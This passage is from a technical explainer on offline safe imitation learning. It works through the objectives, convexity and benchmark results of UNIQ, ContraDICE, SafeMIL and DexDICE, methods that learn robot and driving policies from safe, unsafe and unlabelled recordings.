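$$\min_\pi\,\min_r\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d_B}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}[r]-H(\pi)+\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ favours random behaviour, and $\psi$ is a convex penalty on large rewards. In ordinary imitation learning, training adjusts the reward to score the expert above the learner and adjusts the policy to close that gap. In UNIQ, training adjusts both to widen the gap between the learner's score and the bad drivers' score, so Hoang and colleagues call the problem cooperative. Without the penalty $\psi$, the reward could widen this gap without limit just by growing.

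Solving for the best reward with the policy held fixed shows what the pair is doing. The inner minimum is $-\psi^*(d_\pi-d_B)$, where $\psi^*(x)$ is the largest value of $\sum r\,x-\psi(r)$ over all rewards. What remains is to maximise

$$\psi^*(d_\pi-d_B)+H(\pi),$$

which is a measure of distance from the bad recordings plus entropy. If $\psi$ is half the sum of squared rewards, for instance, the distance is half the sum of squared differences between the two occupancies. (The paper's own statement of this result subtracts the entropy, which looks like a sign error.)

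UNIQ doesn't search over rewards and policies separately. It trains a single function $Q(s,a)$, from which both follow. The policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$. With $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, the reward is $Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. The objective becomes

$$\min_Q\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{d_B}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[V(s_0)]+\psi(r)\Big\}.$$

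IQ-Learn, the imitation method that UNIQ adapts, has the same first two terms in its objective, with an expert in place of the bad drivers. These terms are concave because $V$ is convex in $Q$ and appears with a minus sign. That makes them easy to maximise, as IQ-Learn does, but UNIQ has to minimise them along with a penalty that is generally convex.

Hoang and colleagues state that the sum is neither convex nor concave, and a small example (an original calculation) confirms it. Take the fork with the road ahead closed, a single decision with $\gamma=0$, and bad drivers who turn each way half the time. With a penalty of one eighth of the sum of squared rewards, the objective is

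$$\tfrac12(Q_L+Q_R)-\log\big(e^{Q_L}+e^{Q_R}\big)+\tfrac18\big(Q_L^2+Q_R^2\big).$$

It has two equally low minima. The learner turns left on 98% of trips at one and right on 98% at the other. Between them, where $Q_L$ and $Q_R$ are equal, the value is higher. A separation constraint produces the same split, so moving the problem into $Q$-space hasn't removed it.

Hoang and colleagues tested UNIQ on Safety-Gym navigation tasks, where a point robot or a car has to reach goals or press buttons. They trained one policy without constraints to supply unsafe runs and another to supply safe ones. The table covers the setting where the unlabelled collection contains 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe runs.

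| Task | Return: clone everything | SafeDICE | UNIQ | Cost: clone everything | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 27.1 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 48.8 | 46.8 | 27.1 |
| Car, goal | 34.1 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 31.0 |
| Point, button | 29.2 | 28.8 | 10.3 | 118.7 | 114.6 | 19.1 |
| Car, button | 21.0 | 21.4 | 5.1 | 191.4 | 198.1 | 65.8 |

SafeDICE performed almost the same as copying all the recorded behaviour. UNIQ cut cost by 40% to 84%, but it lost most of the return on the button tasks. Unsafe runs had much higher returns than safe ones on those tasks, and UNIQ's objective includes nothing about the task.

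Two other settings used 100 and 1,600 safe runs with the same number of unsafe ones. The paper labels the 100-run setting the easiest, but plain cloning's cost rises on every task from the "easiest" setting to the "hardest", so the labels are probably reversed. On the car's goal task, UNIQ's cost was 15.4 in the first setting, 31.0 in the second and 53.1 in the third, where plain cloning's was 56.2.

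That pattern is hard to reconcile with the paper's theoretical claim that the result doesn't depend on the quality of the unlabelled data. The claim is about training $Q$, where the ratio $d_B/d_U$ corrects for the make-up of that data. But UNIQ then extracts its policy by weighted cloning of the same data, so there is little safe behaviour to clone if few of the runs are safe.

In tests on two tasks with 25 to 500 recordings of unsafe behaviour, adding recordings tended to lower every method's cost. UNIQ's cost fell the most and ended up lower than that of a policy cloned purely from safe runs. On two speed-limit tasks, one with a half-cheetah and one with an ant, UNIQ needed only five unsafe recordings to achieve a clearly lower cost than SafeDICE.

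### Weighing bad recordings against good ones

ContraDICE (2025), which compares good and bad demonstrations, needs at least one good run but gets a convex problem in return. Its objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_G)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_B).$$

The second term pushes the learner away from the bad drivers and is concave on its own. To see why the total can still be convex, write out both logarithms and insert $d_U$ into each:

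$$\log\frac{d_\pi}{d_G}=\log\frac{d_\pi}{d_U}-\log\frac{d_G}{d_U},\qquad \log\frac{d_\pi}{d_B}=\log\frac{d_\pi}{d_U}-\log\frac{d_B}{d_U}.$$

Subtracting $\alpha$ times the second from the first and averaging over $d_\pi$ gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\,\|\,d_U)-\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,\Psi_\alpha(s,a),\qquad \Psi_\alpha=\log\frac{d_G}{d_U}-\alpha\log\frac{d_B}{d_U}.$$

The sum is linear in $d_\pi$ because $\Psi_\alpha$ depends only on the recordings. The KL term is convex. When $\alpha\le1$, its coefficient is nonnegative, so the whole objective is convex.

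The proof works because $d_\pi\log d_\pi$ appears in the same form in both divergences. Chi-squared lacks this property, and the weighted difference of the two chi-squared divergences has curvature $2/d_G-2\alpha/d_B$ at a state-action pair, which is negative wherever the bad drivers' share is less than $\alpha$ times the good drivers' share. Hoang and colleagues also warn that convexity can fail for other f-divergences, so they use KL.

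At $\alpha=1$ the KL term disappears, leaving only the log-ratio reward, so nothing in the objective keeps the learner near the recorded data. ContraDICE's algorithm also fails there because it divides by $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha>1$ the objective is concave, which favours solutions at corners of the occupancy polytope.

A single decision shows how the learner changes on the way to $\alpha=1$. There the minimum has a closed form (an original derivation):

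$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_G(a)}{\pi_B(a)^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

Suppose good drivers at the fork go straight on 98% of trips and left on 1.9%, while bad drivers go straight on 19% and left on nearly all the rest. Right turns are so rare in both sets that the classifiers' estimates of their frequency are guesses, 0.1% for good drivers and 0.001% for bad ones.

| $\alpha$ | Left | Right | Straight |
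|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 51% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

Increasing $\alpha$ removes the left turns almost at once. Above about 0.7, it also sends the learner off the other cliff, because the learner is relying on a ratio of two very small estimates. Convexity ensures only that training can find the minimum, so it doesn't prevent this failure. Cloning offers some protection, because the learner can copy a right turn only if some recorded driver made one.

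The practical algorithm also departs from the theory because the exact objective in $Q$ contains an exponential that makes training unstable. Hoang and colleagues replace the exponential with its tangent line. The new objective is still convex in $Q$, but it is a lower bound on the original, so minimising it over $Q$ doesn't guarantee that the original objective falls.

Experiments with ContraDICE used 18 datasets of simulated walking, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks. Each contained one good run, 10 or 25 bad ones, and an unlabelled collection of mostly poor runs with some expert ones. On a scale where 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert, ContraDICE averaged 94.1, compared with 78.8 without the bad runs. Avoidance therefore added about 15 points on average, with gains ranging from almost nothing on one door-opening dataset to 58 points on one where a hand moves a ball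 to a target. SafeDICE averaged 19.5, though it didn't receive the good run.

The experiments by Hoang and colleagues show that a learner can get useful information from examples of what not to do, at least when it also has a good example and $\alpha$ is set separately for each task. They are not evidence about safety, because the "bad" runs were only unskilled, some of them random, and the scores measure return instead of cost.

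### Inferring a cost from labelled runs

Another approach learns a cost from the recordings of unsafe behaviour instead of maximising a distance. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) trains a network $\hat c(s,a)$ to score each state-action pair between 0 and 1, although it has labels only for whole runs. It uses *multiple instance learning*, a technique for data in which each label describes a group rather than its individual members.

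The method forms groups, or bags, of $K$ runs. Some bags come entirely from the bad recordings and others from the unlabelled collection. If a share $p$ of the unlabelled runs is safe, an unlabelled bag contains at least one safe run with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. When one run in five is safe, that is 89% for a bag of 10 and 99% for a bag of 20. A bag's score $S$ is the average predicted discounted cost of its runs, and training minimises

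$$-\log\frac{e^{S_{\text{bad}}}}{e^{S_{\text{bad}}}+e^{S_{\text{unlabelled}}}},$$

which raises the bad bag's score above the unlabelled one's. SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled collection and gives each run a weight of $e^{-\hat C/\beta}$, where $\hat C$ is its predicted total cost and $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour cheap runs.

The theory assumes that all bad runs have similar costs, so a single safe run is enough to lower an unlabelled bag's score below a bad bag's. But suppose bad runs cost either 30 or 90, with equal probability, and a safe run costs 5. A bag of ten bad runs then scores higher than a bag of nine bad runs and one safe run only 68% of the time, because random variation in the bad runs' costs can outweigh the effect of one safe run. Larger bags reduce this noise. Burnwal and colleagues also rely on large bags when they cut runs into short segments to save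 computation, since a segment of a bad run may contain nothing bad.

They report that on a benchmark of recorded data for offline safe reinforcement learning, SafeMIL's median safety performance was 3.7 times better than the best competing method's, with no loss of reward. The tasks included a walker, a swimmer and an ant under speed limits, with five runs each. OSIL, their 2026 method, also infers a cost. It performed worse with fewer bad runs, which suggests that this approach also depends on coverage.

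SafeMIL's training only compares bags with each other, so the costs it learns have no fixed scale. A designer therefore can't use them to set a limit such as 25 crashes per thousand trips.

### Staying within what safe drivers did

DexDICE, which Seo and colleagues published in November 2026, uses no recordings labelled bad. It learns from ten safe runs that may be slow, ten high-performing runs that may be unsafe, and an unlabelled collection. Its problem is

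$$\min_d\;\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,a)=0\ \text{ wherever }\ d_S(s,a)=0,$$

along with the flow equations, where $d_P$ is the occupancy of the high performers and $d_S$ that of the safe drivers. The learner gets as close as it can to the high performers without doing anything the safe drivers never did.

Such a *support constraint* lets the learner drive faster than the safe drivers usually do. Suppose safe drivers go at 20 km/h 90% of the time and at 60 the rest, while high performers spend 1% of their time at 20, 49% at 60 and 50% at 120. The constraint rules out 120 and leaves the learner driving at 60 for 98% of the time. A learner confined to the two lower speeds but penalised equally for its KL divergence from each group would be needlessly cautious, driving at 60 for only 70% of the time.

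The constraint is also convex, since any mixture of occupancies that avoid a set of state-action pairs also avoids that set. Finding the set is difficult. DexDICE trains a classifier to tell safe runs from unlabelled ones and rejects every pair whose ratio $d_S/d_U$ falls below a threshold. The designer sets this threshold through a parameter $\kappa$, the share of known safe pairs they are willing to reject by mistake.

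Seo and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01 in their main experiments. Their guarantee of no unsafe visits requires $\kappa$ to exceed a certain minimum by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent safe pairs and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. With $\delta=0.05$, a $\kappa$ of 0.01 needs more than 18,000 pairs even if the minimum is zero. Ten recordings of 1,000 steps supply 10,000, and successive steps of a run are far from independent.

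The guarantee also assumes that safe recordings contain no unsafe state-action pairs. In the benchmark, a run counts as safe if its total cost stays below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, so a safe run can include many costly steps. The support constraint would let the learner repeat those steps without limit. The guarantee also doesn't cover the trained policy. In a test on six tasks, 15% of that policy's actions fell outside the estimated safe set. Correcting each action just before the robot took it reduced this to 0.9% and lowered the average return by 4%.

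Even so, the results are good. The benchmark has 38 tasks in three groups, including MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The table compares DexDICE at its fixed setting to a version that replaces the support constraint with a penalty on KL divergence from the safe runs. Returns are scaled so that 0 is the lowest in the data and 1 is the highest.

| Group | Within the cost limit: DexDICE | KL penalty | Return: DexDICE | KL penalty |
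|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21) | 17 | 18 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 7 | 5 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 7 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

DexDICE met the limit on 31 tasks, and the KL penalty met it on 32. The support constraint therefore improved return rather than safety, as the speed example would suggest. Counting near-ties, DexDICE had the highest return among methods within the limit on 19 tasks. It performed poorly when it had only two safe recordings, and also when almost none of the high performers' runs were safe.

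Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a wheeled robot that had to get past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs, of which ten were deliberately aggressive and ten cautious. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, in 16.9 seconds on average. A policy cloned from the cautious runs took 36.0 seconds and succeeded eight times. Another method that penalises divergence was as fast as DexDICE and succeeded eight times, but ten trials are too few to rank the two.

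A wider comparison adds SafeDICE and several methods that are given different information. COptiDICE, CDT, TraC and FISOR receive the true reward and cost of every recorded step. ICSDICE receives true rewards and safe runs, and infers the cost.

| Method | Learns from | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| DexDICE, fixed $\kappa$ | Safe, high-performing and unlabelled runs | 31 |
| DexDICE, best $\kappa$ for each task | The same | 36 |
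| SafeDICE | Bad and high-performing runs | 18 |
| ICSDICE | True rewards, safe and unlabelled runs | 16 |
| COptiDICE | True rewards and costs | 19 |
| CDT | True rewards and costs | 20 |
| TraC | True rewards and costs | 30 |
| FISOR | True rewards and costs | 34 |

Seo and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. For each task, they report DexDICE's results at the best of six values of $\kappa$, chosen afterwards from the test results. To choose this way, a designer would have to deploy all six policies and measure their costs. At its fixed setting of $\kappa$, DexDICE still easily beat SafeDICE. FISOR, which had access to true costs, was safe on more tasks than DexDICE but usually earned less reward.

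SafeDICE's 20 failures are the closest we have to a direct test of whether gaps in the bad recordings cause harm. Seo and colleagues blame the failures on such gaps, as the coverage bound would predict, but they didn't test this by giving SafeDICE more or different bad recordings. Four of the failures were also within 10% of the limit.

Their list of inputs suggests another explanation, which is that SafeDICE had too little safe behaviour to copy. The list shows that SafeDICE learned from bad runs and high-performing runs. On the seven tasks where it did worst, with a cost more than twice the limit, only 3% to 15% of the high-performing runs were safe. Subtracting bad behaviour from such a set leaves very little safe behaviour to learn from, even if the bad recordings cover the hazards well.
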